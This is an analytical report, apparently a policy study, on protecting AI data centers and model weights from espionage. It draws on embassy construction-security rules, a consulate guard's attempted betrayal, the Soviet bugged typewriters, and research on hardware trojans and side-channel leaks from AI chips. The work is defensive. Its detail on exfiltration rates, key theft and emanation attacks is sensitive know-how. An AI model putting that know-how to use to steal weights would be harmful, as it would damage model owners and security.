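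To count as American, a company must be incorporated in the United States, have its main place of business there and have done similar work before. The test also covers the citizenship of its staff but sets no limit on foreign shareholders, so an American subsidiary of a foreign group could apparently qualify. In a joint venture, American companies must own at least 51 percent of the assets. The main contractor may not subcontract more than half of the contract's value.

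Congress loosened the test in December 2024:

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value above which the rule applies | $10 million | $25 million |
| Qualified bidders needed for the rule to apply | Two | Three |
| US citizens among the company's senior managers in the United States | 80 percent | 65 percent |
| US citizens among supervisors on the site | 80 percent | 65 percent |
| Recent business volume | At least the value of the project | No test |

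The change from two bidders to three makes the rule easier to avoid, because the law reserves contracts for American companies only "where adequate competition exists", which now requires three qualified bids. GAO found in 2009 that at least 49 of the 61 embassy and consulate contracts awarded competitively since 1999 had drawn three or more bids, so up to 12 would fail the present test. One of them is the contract for the consulate in Guangzhou, which drew two bids, although the State Department could still have required cleared companies for the building's secure parts.

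The loosening probably reflects how few companies want the work. In 2007 the State Department told Congress that the pool of qualified American contractors had "nearly reached its capacity". The average number of companies qualifying to bid on each project fell from about eight in 2002 to about four in 2008, though it rose to 13 in between. Contractors told GAO that they had lost money on 42 percent of their contracts, and that finding and keeping cleared Americans was one of the difficulties. Inflation also explains part of the change, since building costs per square meter more than doubled between 2001 and 2008.

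The limit on subcontracting is the part most worth borrowing for a data center, because a long chain of subcontractors makes it hard to know who is on the site and who pays them. Gulf developers might resist this limit for a whole campus, but the owner could apply it only to the secure zone. A quota of American supervisors would help less if the supervisors didn't know the people doing the wiring.

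### How many people a data center would have to recruit

Suppose an AI campus has 5,000 construction workers at its peak. This is not a reported figure for any of the Gulf sites. The Beijing embassy project took 5,000 interviews to find 1,200 cleared candidates, or about 4.2 interviews per cleared candidate. The table uses that ratio to estimate how many interviews it would take to clear the whole workforce or a tenth of it, and compares the results with the number of watchers needed at the Soviet ratio.

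| | All 5,000 workers | 500 workers in the secure zone |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, if every cleared candidate joins the crew | About 20,800 | About 2,080 |
| Interviews, if the owner needs four cleared candidates per place | About 83,300 | About 8,330 |
| Watchers, if the workers are uncleared | 1,500 | 150 |

The second row is included because Beijing needed a pool of 1,200 candidates for a planned crew of 300. ENR does not explain the gap. Some candidates may have dropped out or gone to other embassies. Crews also change during construction. Steelworkers leave before the painters arrive, for example, so more people work on a site over the whole project than at its peak.

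Other assumptions could change the result in either direction. Bagchi's figure was "up to" 5,000 interviews, so the true ratio may have been lower. A much bigger campaign might do worse, since the easiest people to recruit would be hired first. The estimate of a tenth is also a guess about the design. If the model weights are unencrypted throughout the computing hall, the secure zone and its crew will be much larger.

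The interviews would cost little compared with the workers. At two hours each, 20,800 interviews would take about 21 person-years of work. If each cleared American cost $200,000 a year more than a local worker, a crew of 500 would add $200 million over two years, or about 0.7 percent of the $30 billion planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE. A crew of 5,000 would add $2 billion. An owner could probably afford the smaller crew easily and might be able to afford the larger one. But the Beijing contractor had trouble finding a few hundred workers, so it is doubtful that 5,000 suitable people would move to the Gulf.

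The supply of skilled tradespeople would be the tightest limit. An AI campus needs many electricians, pipefitters and controls technicians. Companies building data centers in the United States want the same people, so a cleared electrician can earn good money without going abroad.

There is also little time to assemble a cleared crew. G42 hoped to open its first 200 megawatts less than two years after the UAE deal, while the American stage of construction in Beijing was planned to take two years by itself. The contractor in Beijing screened candidates while Chinese crews were still working on the foundations, and a data center owner should start screening at least that early. Otherwise the shell will be finished before a crew is ready, and the developer will offer to lend its own workers.

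### Clearances, visas and private vetting

The US government normally grants security clearances only to people who need classified information for government work, so a company can't simply buy them. Model weights don't qualify as classified information. Even with a government sponsor, a top secret investigation can take many months. The company could hire workers already cleared for embassy or military jobs, but that would take them away from the State Department without increasing the total number of cleared workers.

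Private vetting would be an adequate substitute for government clearance on most of the campus. With a worker's consent, an employer can check identity, criminal records, past jobs and debts. But it can't search the CIA's files, and it may not learn that an applicant's former employer was a front for an intelligence service. The owner should therefore ask the US government to help vet the few dozen people who will install the secure zone's network and door controls, perhaps as part of the chip license.

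Host-country labor rules could make it hard to use even a well-recruited American crew. The workers need visas, and the Gulf states also press private companies to employ more of their own citizens. The owner would have to negotiate an exemption for the secure zone along with the other building terms. American employment law may also restrict a company from hiring only citizens when no law or government contract requires it. Requiring workers to pass vetting would be easier to defend than requiring citizenship, and would better identify who can be trusted.

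An American electrician in Abu Dhabi would not have the immunity that the workers in Beijing had, and could face police pressure over a traffic accident or an unpaid debt. The owner can reduce the danger with short tours, housing on the campus and a lawyer on call at all hours. The owner should also make it safe to report an approach, because a worker who expects to be fired for reporting one will probably keep quiet.

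### The guard who tried to sell the Guangzhou consulate

Like the Beijing embassy, the new consulate in Guangzhou used both American and Chinese builders. The consulate's *Consulate General Fact Sheet* lists an American general contractor, B.L. Harbert International, and a Chinese one, China Huashi Enterprises. More than 800 Chinese and American workers built it between October 2009 and June 2013, at a total cost of $267 million.

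The U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Proffer in Support of Guilty Plea* (2012) describes the site's layers of protection. A wall surrounded the compound, with locked fences inside it. The restricted building had locked doors, and badges controlled who could enter each area. Cleared American guards protected the site, and one of them tried to sell information about it to China.

Bryan Underwood was a former Marine security guard with a top secret clearance. In February 2011 an American agent asked him to report any Chinese attempt to recruit him, and he agreed. His brokerage account held about $69,000 that month. By April, after heavy losses, he owed nearly $90,000. He decided to offer China's Ministry of State Security information about the consulate and access to it for $3 million to $5 million. He planned to claim, if Americans caught him, that he was helping with their investigation.

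In May he smuggled a camera into the restricted building and took 30 photographs, 15 of which showed material classified as secret. He found the positions of the surveillance cameras on a computer at the site and used them to work out a plan that would give Chinese agents about six hours inside, undetected, to plant listening devices. He tried to deliver a letter to the ministry, but a guard there turned him away. He then left the letter in his apartment, hoping Chinese agents would find it during a search.

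American agents questioned him that August, and he later confessed. According to *Former U.S. Consulate Guard Sentenced To Nine Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia), investigators found no evidence that he had passed anything on. The case was ultimately a success, as officials said, but the court papers don't show what first made the agents suspicious. The plan might have gone further if the ministry's guard had accepted the letter.

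The case is a strong argument against treating a clearance as permanent proof of loyalty. Underwood's finances collapsed within weeks, too fast for a check every few years to catch. An employer could ask people in sensitive jobs to report large losses and offer them a confidential loan. A loan covering Underwood's whole debt would have been less than half the extra annual cost assumed above for one cleared worker.

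The Underwood case also shows why guards should not know everything about the system they operate. A data center guard needs to see the live camera feeds during a shift, not a plan of every camera on the site. Nobody should be alone in the secure zone during construction. The SL5 draft already requires pairs, and these should change often enough that a dishonest guard can't choose a partner. Underwood might still have taken a photograph while a partner looked away, but it would have been much harder for him to arrange six undisturbed hours for a team of foreign agents.

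## Controlling materials and shipping

A trustworthy electrician can still install a part that someone altered at the factory, so the construction security plan has to cover where materials come from and how they travel. Under American rules, the builder can buy an item fairly freely and ship it normally if inspectors can reliably examine it on site. Otherwise, the builder has to control it from purchase to installation.

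### Which materials inspectors can check

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center publishes a checklist of nearly 80 building materials, from water and sand to generators. For each one, the project team marks whether it is inspectable and chooses among five methods: X-ray, ultrasound, a metal detector, looking at it, or destroying a sample. The form comes with the answers blank, so the same item can be inspectable on one project and non-inspectable on another. Notes on the form suggest how to check some of the materials:

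| Material | Check |
|---|---|
| Cement, sand and gravel | Pour through a mesh, and use a magnet now and then to look for metal |
| Reinforcing bars | Test at least 10 percent with ultrasound for internal voids, or cut some open |
| Stone used inside the building | Destroy a random 3 percent |
| Tiles | Unpack the bundles and examine no more than two tiles at a time |
| Furniture with lamps or wiring | Take it apart and inspect the electrical parts separately |
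| Pipes and mechanical equipment | Inspect before anyone adds tape or insulation |

Inspectors may approve ordinary commercial metalwork by visual inspection, but custom metalwork counts as non-inspectable unless a construction surveillance technician was present when it was made. Precast concrete, the material that compromised the Moscow chancery, is acceptable only if a technician inspects it during casting or it comes from the United States by secure shipment.

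Any item counts as non-inspectable if the site has no approved way to inspect it. A pallet-sized X-ray machine could therefore pay for itself by letting the builder ship a lot of freight without an escort.

### Reinforcing bars, from purchase to concrete

A builder working outside an embassy compound may need steel reinforcing bars for the floor of a secure room. If the project has classed the bars as inspectable, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center lets the builder order them from an American supplier without security restrictions. The builder needs the accrediting official's advance approval to buy them in the host country or a third country. The builder cannot buy them from countries with a critical rating for technical intelligence or from those on a separate State Department list.

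The bars can travel by ordinary ship and truck. When they arrive, inspectors test the sample with ultrasound, and the whole load then stays in secure storage until the crew needs it. The builder may skip the inspection only if the bars were under secure control from purchase onward.

Even if the test always recognizes an altered bar, testing a tenth of the bars leaves a 90 percent chance of missing a single altered one. If 22 bars have been altered, the chance of catching at least one is about 90 percent. The Soviets used altered steel throughout the building in Moscow, so the test would probably have exposed their method, provided that the alterations showed up on ultrasound.

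### A cooling controller, from purchase to installation

A controller is a small computer that runs pumps, fans or valves. Someone could add a chip to its circuit board or hide instructions in its software, and an X-ray might reveal neither. Under the embassy rules, a controller that inspectors could not check would go through these steps:

1. **Purchase.** The builder buys it from an American supplier or through another channel that the accrediting official has approved. The State Department's *12 FAM 350 Construction Security, Construction Materials, and Transit Security* (1994) classifies any message that links materials to a controlled access area, so the supplier should not learn where the controller is going.
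2. **Packing.** It goes into a container in good enough condition to protect it. If nobody will escort the container, trained officers fit it with devices that show whether anyone has tampered with it. American officials call such a container "trapped".
3. **Journey.** It leaves from the United States, a secure logistics facility or a low-threat third country. The rules prefer American military transport, then American-flagged carriers, then foreign ones.
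4. **Storage.** Trained staff remove the devices, and the controller goes straight into the secure storage area.
5. **Installation.** It stays under control until a worker installs it.

Under the State Department's *12 FAM 090 Definitions of Diplomatic Security Terms* (2003), control has to begin when someone first identifies the site that the material is for. Before then, an attacker would have no particular reason to choose one controller over thousands of identical ones. A data center owner could therefore order controllers for the whole campus and decide as late as possible which ones will go into the secure zone. The owner could also leave the name of the secure hall off purchase orders and shipping labels at no cost.

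Diplomatic couriers handle much of the escorted freight. According to Crawley's *From Pouches to Cargo*, they took on this work after two discoveries in Moscow in the 1980s: typewriters that recorded every keystroke, and the bugs in the new chancery. There are just over 100 couriers, and they oversee all construction materials for State Department buildings abroad that handle classified information.

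When cargo goes by air, a courier and a second cleared American ideally count the packages as they are loaded into the hold. The second American watches until the cargo door closes and the plane leaves, while the courier flies with the cargo in case the plane is diverted. Another American meets the plane but may be late, so the courier hurries down to the tarmac as soon as the door opens. On long truck routes in Europe, fresh drivers and couriers take over along the way so that the cargo keeps moving.

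A data center owner could escort a few pallets of controllers. The State Department found that commercial cargo airlines were usually cheaper than military flights, and they let couriers ride with the crew, though a private company would have to negotiate the same access. Escorts are less practical at sea, since nobody can watch a container stacked below deck for weeks. Trapped containers would be better for heavy equipment.

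### Secure storage on the site

Secure shipping protects materials only if they are also stored securely after they arrive. The standard secure storage area is a room with solid walls from floor slab to ceiling slab and a strong door with an approved lock. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also allows a locked and alarmed shipping container inside a secure perimeter, or a fenced area that a cleared American watches directly. Cleared American guards, or other Americans with at least a Secret clearance, control the storage area.

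Bonham and Brown write that everything a crew will install in a SCIF, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", must go into this store after inspection or approval. Tools get similar treatment, and workers must leave their toolboxes locked on site overnight.

A data center would need a much larger secure storage area than an embassy. A large transformer won't fit in a locked room, so it would probably have to be kept in a watched, fenced area. The owner can reduce the time it must be guarded by having heavy equipment arrive shortly before installation, though this leaves less slack if a ship is late.

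One person should not control both the storeroom and its records, because a dishonest guard could then swap a part and change the serial number in the log. A swap would be much harder to hide if the installer checked the serial number against a copy of the log kept outside the country.

### When a shipment counts as compromised

Under the rules, a shipment can be considered compromised without proof of tampering. An escorted shipment is compromised as soon as the escort loses both physical custody and sight of it, even briefly. A trapped container is compromised if its devices show signs of tampering or if it departs unacceptably from the approved transit plan, which could include an unexplained night in the wrong port.

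If the State Department knew or suspected that non-inspectable items had been compromised, it barred them from the secure area but let builders use them elsewhere in the same building. Compromised inspectable items could still go into the secure area if inspectors checked them again by an approved method and the department's security bureau agreed.

An AI campus is well placed to follow this rule because it has many other uses for rejected goods. If a cooling controller meant for the secure zone goes missing for an hour at an airport, the owner can install it in a hall that runs public models and use a spare in the secure zone. The owner mainly loses time. But the hall and the secure zone must not share a control network, or the rejected controller could still reach the equipment that cools the secure zone.

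Customs inspections would often cause trouble for a company. An officer who opens a container fitted with tamper-detection devices would set them off and compromise the shipment, even if the search is innocent. If the construction terms let the owner's staff stay with the cargo, an escort who watches the whole search keeps control of the goods.

### Choosing at random from general stock

Builders can't bring all their materials from the United States, so the rules let cleared Americans pick ordinary materials at random from the general stock for the whole project. They may take up to 25 percent in Categories I and II, where the threat is higher, and 35 percent in Category III. They may take more only if inspectors can check the items individually. The chosen items must go to secure storage as soon as the shipment arrives, before anyone can swap them.

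As worded, the percentage could limit either the share of the general stock that goes into the secure area or the share of the secure area's materials that comes from general stock. The example below uses the first reading.

Suppose a project has 4,000 pipe fittings, and cleared staff choose 1,000 at random for the secure area. If someone has altered one fitting, it has a 25 percent chance of being chosen. If someone has altered four, the chance that all four are left out is about 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, so the chance that at least one is chosen is about 68 percent.

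The last column of the table adds an inspection. It assumes that inspectors X-ray a random tenth of the 4,000 fittings, always recognize an altered one, and reject the entire stock if they find any.

| Altered fittings | At least one enters, 25% chosen | At least one enters, 35% chosen | At least one enters and the X-rays miss them all, 25% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 35% | 23% |
| 4 | 68% | 82% | 45% |
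| 10 | 94% | 99% | 33% |
| 40 | Over 99% | Over 99% | About 1% |

Choosing fittings at random keeps a supplier from targeting the secure area. A supplier who knew which box was going there could put one device in it and be sure of success. Without that knowledge, the supplier has to alter many fittings, most of which will end up where they are useless and someone may find them. Random choice doesn't help if the supplier puts a microphone in every fitting, because any 1,000 fittings chosen will then contain 1,000 microphones.

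Inspection catches mass tampering, but an attacker who altered only four or five fittings would have about a 45 percent chance of getting one in undetected, which is too high for anything important. If inspectors X-rayed a quarter of the stock instead of a tenth, the attacker's best chance would fall to about 25 percent. Checking all 1,000 chosen fittings would be better still, if the test is quick.

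Random selection works better on a large campus because the secure zone can draw its fittings from a larger supply. If the zone needed only 200 of the 4,000 fittings, an attacker would have to alter 14 of them to have an even chance of getting at least one into the zone. If it needed 1,000, the attacker would have to alter only three.

The rules also allow random buying of some non-inspectable items from local shops, though on embassy compounds only in exceptional cases. A cleared American chooses among suppliers, typically three or more, without warning any of them or mentioning the secure area, then takes the goods off the shelf and brings them back under guard. Buyers should avoid returning to the same shops, since a hostile intelligence service could notice the pattern and tamper with the stock.

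Choosing items at random from a supplier's stock would work for a data center's circuit breakers or valves, but suppliers don't keep large transformers in stock. The nearest equivalent would be to order, say, 40 identical cooling units for the campus and randomly choose the 10 that go to the secure hall. This protects less well against altered software, because a factory normally loads the same program into every unit, so altering 40 controllers may take an attacker hardly more work than altering one.

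### What Gladstone AI found about Chinese equipment

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the best-known public warning about these supply chains. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI published the report in April 2025 with many passages blacked out. It examines how the United States could protect a government-backed effort to build AI far more capable than people. For their research, they interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces operators.

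They found that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that an attacker could use for sabotage. They also list generators, uninterruptible power supplies and copper cables as exposed equipment. They say that back-door electronics have turned up in Chinese-made transformers. This would be the most alarming finding if it is right, but the public support they offer is a link to a television network's news story. A substation can contain some Chinese components without having a Chinese-made transformer, so their evidence does not show that most complete transformers come from China.

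Replacement parts are another worry because many critical components were already on back order for years. One attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site. A data center's security manager estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. That attack did not depend on a tampered part, but it shows how much damage an attacker could do by disabling one component that is hard to replace.

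Harris and Harris also predicted that deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers would slow as China kept more of them for its own AI projects. The prediction is plausible but hard to test. They concede that China would not announce such a policy, and rising demand would cause the same delays.

### Sorting a data center's materials

The embassy method can be applied to the main materials in a data center. The judgments in the second and fourth columns are rough and would depend on the design.

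| Material | Can inspectors check it? | What Harris and Harris report about China | Treatment for the secure zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete and steel | Mostly, before pouring | Not among their examples | Buy locally, test, and pour under watch |
| Cable | Partly, by cutting samples from each reel | Copper cable is exposed | Buy power cable at random; ship fiber under control |
| Transformers | Only the outside and simple parts | Most substations contain Chinese components | Watch the factory build them; ship the electronics separately |
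| Switchgear, which routes and cuts off power | Metal parts, but not electronic relays | Not among their examples | Same as transformers |
| Chillers | Pipes and casings, before insulation | They want American production but give no Chinese share | Ship the controllers separately; insulate pipes on site |
| Controllers | Not reliably | Suppliers are more varied, but attackers may still use them | Control from purchase to installation |

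Concrete is the easiest material to control. Cement and gravel are too heavy to ship far, but inspectors can sieve them. A builder who wants to save time with precast panels could station a technician at the local plant, a precaution that would have cost little in Moscow.

Transformers, switchgear and chillers are hard to control mainly because each combines tons of simple metal with a few kilograms of electronics. An owner could order the heavy part without its monitoring and control equipment, send it by ordinary freight, and bring the electronics by escorted flight for vetted staff to install on site. Manufacturers might charge more for this or refuse to honor the warranty, so the owner should raise it with them before ordering. A bare steel casing could still conceal a device, but the device would need power and a way to communicate, and it would overhear little of value in a transformer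 yard.

The embassy rules exempt equipment on a roof next to a SCIF as long as nothing penetrates the SCIF itself. A chiller that sends water into a secure hall would not qualify, because its pipes go through the boundary. An owner could come closer to qualifying by putting a heat exchanger at the wall to keep the outside water out of the hall, but the pipes on the inner side would still need checking.

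Where a part is installed also determines what an attacker could do with it. A compromised transformer could cut the power but would have no direct path to the model weights. A compromised controller inside the secure zone might have one if someone had connected it to the wrong network. A spare transformer from a different manufacturer may be a better use of money than an elaborate search of the original.

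### What a ban on high-threat suppliers would do

The embassy rules ban materials from countries rated critical for technical intelligence, which almost certainly include China. A data center owner could adopt a similar ban and, in order of strictness, refuse complete machines made in China, Chinese electronics in any machine, or anything with a Chinese component, even a bolt.

Banning some suppliers would probably affect the schedule more than the price. Suppose a hall needs $200 million of power and cooling equipment, a quarter of it would have come from banned suppliers, and replacements cost 40 percent more. The ban would then add $20 million. If the replacements also arrived six months late while $1 billion of chips with a five-year life sat idle, the delay would waste another $100 million of the chips' value. At that rate, about five weeks of delay would cost as much as the higher prices.

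An owner could avoid much of this loss by ordering the equipment early or timing the chips to match. A tenant may arrive too late to influence the orders. Work is under way on the first phase of Stargate UAE, so a new ban would mostly affect later halls and spare parts there.

Buying from American suppliers does not guarantee quick delivery either. In October 2025 Stolley and colleagues expected delays for vault doors, special seals and foil barriers because SCIF owners were preparing for stricter shielding rules. The compliance deadline was later withdrawn, which may have eased the rush, but the episode shows how quickly supplies can run short in a small market for secure products.

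Banning Chinese electronics in the secure zone seems the most worthwhile of the three bans, because it covers the parts that inspectors can't check, and those parts make up a small share of the cost. Banning Chinese copper cable would do less good, because an inspector can cut it open to check it. Banning every Chinese component would be very hard to enforce, because a supplier may not know who made the components inside the parts it buys.

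A ban on one country would leave other weaknesses. Harris and Harris report that a single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, the chips that monitor servers even when the servers are off. They expect Chinese intelligence to target the company. They recommend requiring suppliers to disclose where such chips come from and using more than one supplier for both the chips and their built-in software.

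### Whether anything less than full control is enough

A former intelligence official, comparing advanced AI with weapons of mass destruction, told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is full control of the supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing every component. Harris and Harris add that screening equipment on arrival helps, but is inadequate against an attacker who controls much of the supply chain, because parts can be altered in ways that screening would not catch. They were not free to describe these methods, so readers can't judge how common or expensive they are.

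The embassy rules do not require government control of the whole supply chain. Builders can use American suppliers without tracing where the copper was mined. Even for the Beijing embassy's most sensitive tower, which Americans built entirely from American materials, the government did not have to own the mines. The rules also let builders buy inspectable goods abroad, test a tenth of the steel, choose fittings at random, and use foreign-flagged ships when nothing better is available. In exceptional circumstances, a site security manager can depart from the purchasing rules with a waiver.

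The official may still be right, because the results of searches in finished embassies are secret and nobody outside the government can tell how often tampered materials have slipped through. But full control would not meet the standard of "guaranteed" either. The mines, factories and ships would all have employees, and a foreign government could recruit one of them. Bryan Underwood tried to get himself recruited in Guangzhou.

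Full control would also take too long for the current projects. Harris and Harris expect that moving production to the United States or its allies would take years, and they accept that security has to be weighed against speed. They worry about a race in which losing a data center for six months could be decisive. The same outage at a commercial campus in Abu Dhabi would be very expensive, but customers could move some of their work to other sites.

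The official's argument is strongest for the few kinds of equipment that contain computers, sit inside the secure zone and can't be inspected. For this equipment, the embassy rules may be too lenient, because an American supplier can sell a controller assembled in Ohio around a Chinese circuit board. Bonham and Brown note that construction security plans for overseas projects address country of origin, but a label on the finished product gives little information about the parts inside. The owner should ask for a list of every chip and its maker, send an inspector to the assembly plant, and load the software from a verified copy.

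## Finding hidden devices and limiting emanations

A builder who buys from trusted suppliers and escorts the crates can still end up with a hidden device, because one bribed worker or one altered chip is enough. The harm the device does depends on what it can pick up and how fast it can send that out of the building.

### What a hidden device could gain

A microphone hidden in an ambassador's office is useful from the first conversation it picks up. Understandable speech takes only a few kilobits per second to send, and a spy can use any part of it even if the rest is lost. Model weights are much harder to steal with a hidden device because they are huge, they move between chips far faster than a small transmitter could send them, and half a set may be useless.

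One terabyte, the size assumed earlier for a set of weights, is 8 trillion bits. Dividing by the sending rate gives the time a thief would need:

| Sending rate | One terabyte of weights | A 256-bit encryption key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes | Almost no time |

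At the slowest rate, stealing the model would take centuries, and it would be obsolete long before the transfer finished. Ninety-three days is short enough to worry about, but the device would have to transmit continuously throughout without anyone noticing. Ten devices could finish in about nine days, though each additional device raises the chance of discovery. The fastest rate is that of an ordinary fiber link, which any large data center has, so a thief who controls a server there has little reason to use a radio.

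An encryption key is a much better target for a small device. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a thief who breaks into a backup service, copies the encrypted weights, and then needs to get only a small key out of the company's main development server. In the Gulf, someone with access to the fiber outside the hall could record the encrypted weights as they arrive and wait for a chance to steal the key. Changing the key afterwards would not help, because the old key would still decrypt the recording.

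The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for AI chips with a separate protected store for keys that the rest of the server can't read. It also calls for two people to authorize any operation on the most valuable weights, with the secret split between them, so a camera over one administrator's keyboard would capture only part of what a thief needs.

The draft limits how fast data can leave each Weight Enclave. This works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, which is easier to arrange for a company's internal research than for a commercial hall. A hall that sends its customers 10 million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about 32 bits each, needs 320 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte in seven hours.

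Splitting that hall into 100 enclaves, each with a hundredth of the capacity, would raise the time to 29 days for a thief who controls one enclave. A thief who controls all 100 could take a different piece from each and still finish in seven hours. For the split to achieve much, each enclave needs its own administrators and management system.

### The bugged typewriters in Moscow

The best-documented case of tampered office equipment comes from the old American embassy in Moscow, which was still in use while Soviet crews built its replacement. Soviet intelligence hid bugs in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 at the embassy and three at the consulate in Leningrad, according to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's operation to replace the embassy's equipment and find the bugs was called Project GUNMAN.

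A Selectric prints with a ball that has characters embossed on it. When a typist presses a key, small metal arms turn and tilt the ball to bring the right character to the paper. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with nonmagnetic ones that had a strong magnet in the tip. They also replaced a metal bar that ran the length of the machine with one that looked solid but contained electronics. Sensors in the bar detected the magnets' movement, and the circuit turned each keystroke into a four-bit code. After eight characters, it sent the codes by radio in a very short burst to a listening post nearby.

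Four bits allow only 16 codes, fewer than the characters on the ball, so some keystrokes were ambiguous. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball did not move for them. NSA analysts worked out that the Soviets could probably recover the text using probability.

The typewriter also shows that a bug can be valuable while sending very little data. A quick typist produces about five characters a second, or 20 bits per second in the Soviet code. At that rate, a bug would need more than 12,000 years to send a terabyte, but about 13 seconds to send a 256-bit key.

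The first bugged typewriter reached Moscow in October 1976 and the last in January 1984, so the operation went unnoticed for about eight years. The Soviets produced five versions of the bug, some powered by batteries and others by the typewriter. A skilled technician could have installed a bug in half an hour, most likely while Soviet customs held the machines. Customs officers in the Gulf who open a crate of servers might have much longer than that to work on them.

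American searchers came close to finding the bugs in 1978, when they found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out its purpose. A technician examined typewriters the same year but X-rayed only the motor, the switch and a capacitor, assuming that a bug would tap the machine's power supply, when the bugs of that period ran on batteries.

The discovery began in August 1983, when the NSA learned from an ally that a sophisticated Soviet bug had been found in equipment at the ally's embassy. NSA officials decided to replace almost everything at the American embassy that plugged into a wall and to examine the old equipment in the United States, where they could take it apart without Soviet interference. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984.

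The embassy had no central inventory, and the NSA often found that a machine did not match its diagram. The NSA X-rayed and took apart every replacement item before shipping it, so that inspectors would have a record to compare with later. About 10 tons of new equipment went to Moscow under several layers of tamper detection, and about 11 tons of equipment came back. The Soviets switched off the embassy's elevator for maintenance after the first day of deliveries, so staff had to carry most of the equipment by hand. The NSA could find only 50 of the 250 new typewriters the embassy needed, so it started by replacing the typewriters in the most sensitive areas.

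About 25 people searched the returned equipment, partly in trailers at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning, the engineers argued over whether they had found a bug, since some models had memory that could explain the extra circuits. They decided it was a bug because of the number of circuits inside a metal bar in the machine.

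Nobody could establish how much the Soviets had learned. The FBI tried to find out who had used each machine, but the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years. A data center owner should record each server's rack and what it ran, and keep those records for longer than the server lasts.

Maneki's account relies heavily on interviews with NSA employees and portrays their agency more favorably than the State Department. The technical findings are more reliable because the engineers had 16 bugs to study.

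### Servers and their management controllers

Many NSA staff had expected to find the bug in a cipher machine. A typewriter was a better target because it handled the text before anyone encrypted it. The Soviets evidently understood the danger, since they did not let their own staff type classified documents on electric machines.

An attacker could do something similar in several places in an AI server. One is the baseboard management controller, which monitors the server. Harris and Harris point out that it can read the firmware, the built-in software that links the hardware to the operating system. It also has a network connection, so a compromised controller may not need a radio. They redacted their description of what an attacker could do with a compromised controller, but the controller's position in the server is reason enough to take the risk seriously.

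Cleared builders and solid walls do not secure this controller, because it arrives inside the server, often after the construction crew has left. The technicians who install the server have no reason to open it. Controlled shipping protects the controller in transit but not at the factory.

Harris and Harris report that every Nvidia DGX server contains controllers from ASPEED, the Taiwanese market leader. They recommend a simple American-made replacement that experts could easily audit. They also report that the controller is modular in newer Blackwell systems. An owner might therefore be able to buy the servers normally and swap in controllers from a different source. Until such parts are available, the owner can at least put the controllers on a separate network with no path to the outside.

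The NSA's method of comparing each item with a known good example would also work for servers. Inspectors could take apart a few from each batch, record every board in detail and compare X-rays of the rest. Like the engineers in 1984, they would find unfamiliar parts that may be harmless, because manufacturers change components during production. The owner should require the supplier to report every change in advance, so that inspectors need to investigate only unexplained changes.

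An alteration inside a chip would be much harder to see. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify an AI chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. Their draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, including X-rays and electrical tests. The buyer would also test a sample of chips to check that they reject unauthorized software and block the host server from accessing their memory. These tests would catch a chip that lacks the promised protections, but they might miss an extra circuit that, like the typewriter bugs, could stay inactive until someone sent it a signal.

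*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden circuit in a wireless device with an AI chip. The circuit leaks the model's weights through a concealed radio channel, and the researchers demonstrated the attack in hardware with four AI models. The attack is easier on a phone or sensor because it already has a transmitter and usually runs a small model. A server with no wireless parts would have to send the data another way, and a frontier model's weights would take far longer to send.

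### What AI chips give off

Researchers have recently measured how much outsiders can learn from the emanations of untampered AI chips, mostly with single graphics cards.

The longest distances come from *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026. They tested five consumer graphics cards, using an antenna and radio receiver that fit in a backpack. Their system recovered the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, but not the weights. On average, it identified 97.6 percent of the layer sequence correctly. In a test with one card, accuracy was about 87 percent at five meters but fell to 42 percent at seven. A concrete wall made almost no difference.

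In a preliminary test, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 meters. An intelligence service would presumably have better equipment. But accuracy dropped to about 70 percent when the researchers trained the system on one generation of cards and tested it on another. They left computers with several cards for future work. An AI hall has thousands of chips running at once, and their overlapping signals would probably be much harder to separate.

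Stealing weights from a distance is far less advanced. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe directly over a small Nvidia chip and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a simple image model. They then pointed an antenna at a consumer graphics card running a language model with about a billion weights, and detected signals related to the weights at 25 centimeters, and at one meter through glass.

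The one-meter test took 2 million recordings. The researchers assumed they already knew seven neighboring weights and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. In the three parts of the model they tested, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. Horvath and colleagues say exploiting the leak from a distance is not yet practical. They note that a thief would have less to recover if a company had fine-tuned a public model by changing only a small share of its weights. The owner of a fully proprietary model is safer in this respect, because the thief would need all of its weights.

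Power cables also leak information. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply wires of one Nvidia H200, a data center chip. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a trained model, and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, below about 20 kilohertz. They did not measure how much of that signal would reach the street through a building's transformers and batteries.

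The probe was meant to help inspectors check how companies use their chips, but a data center owner could also use it as an alarm. If a hall is supposed to serve customers and its power supply shows signs of training, someone may be using the chips without permission. An intruder who has taken over the server's software could fake the server's own readings but not the probe's.

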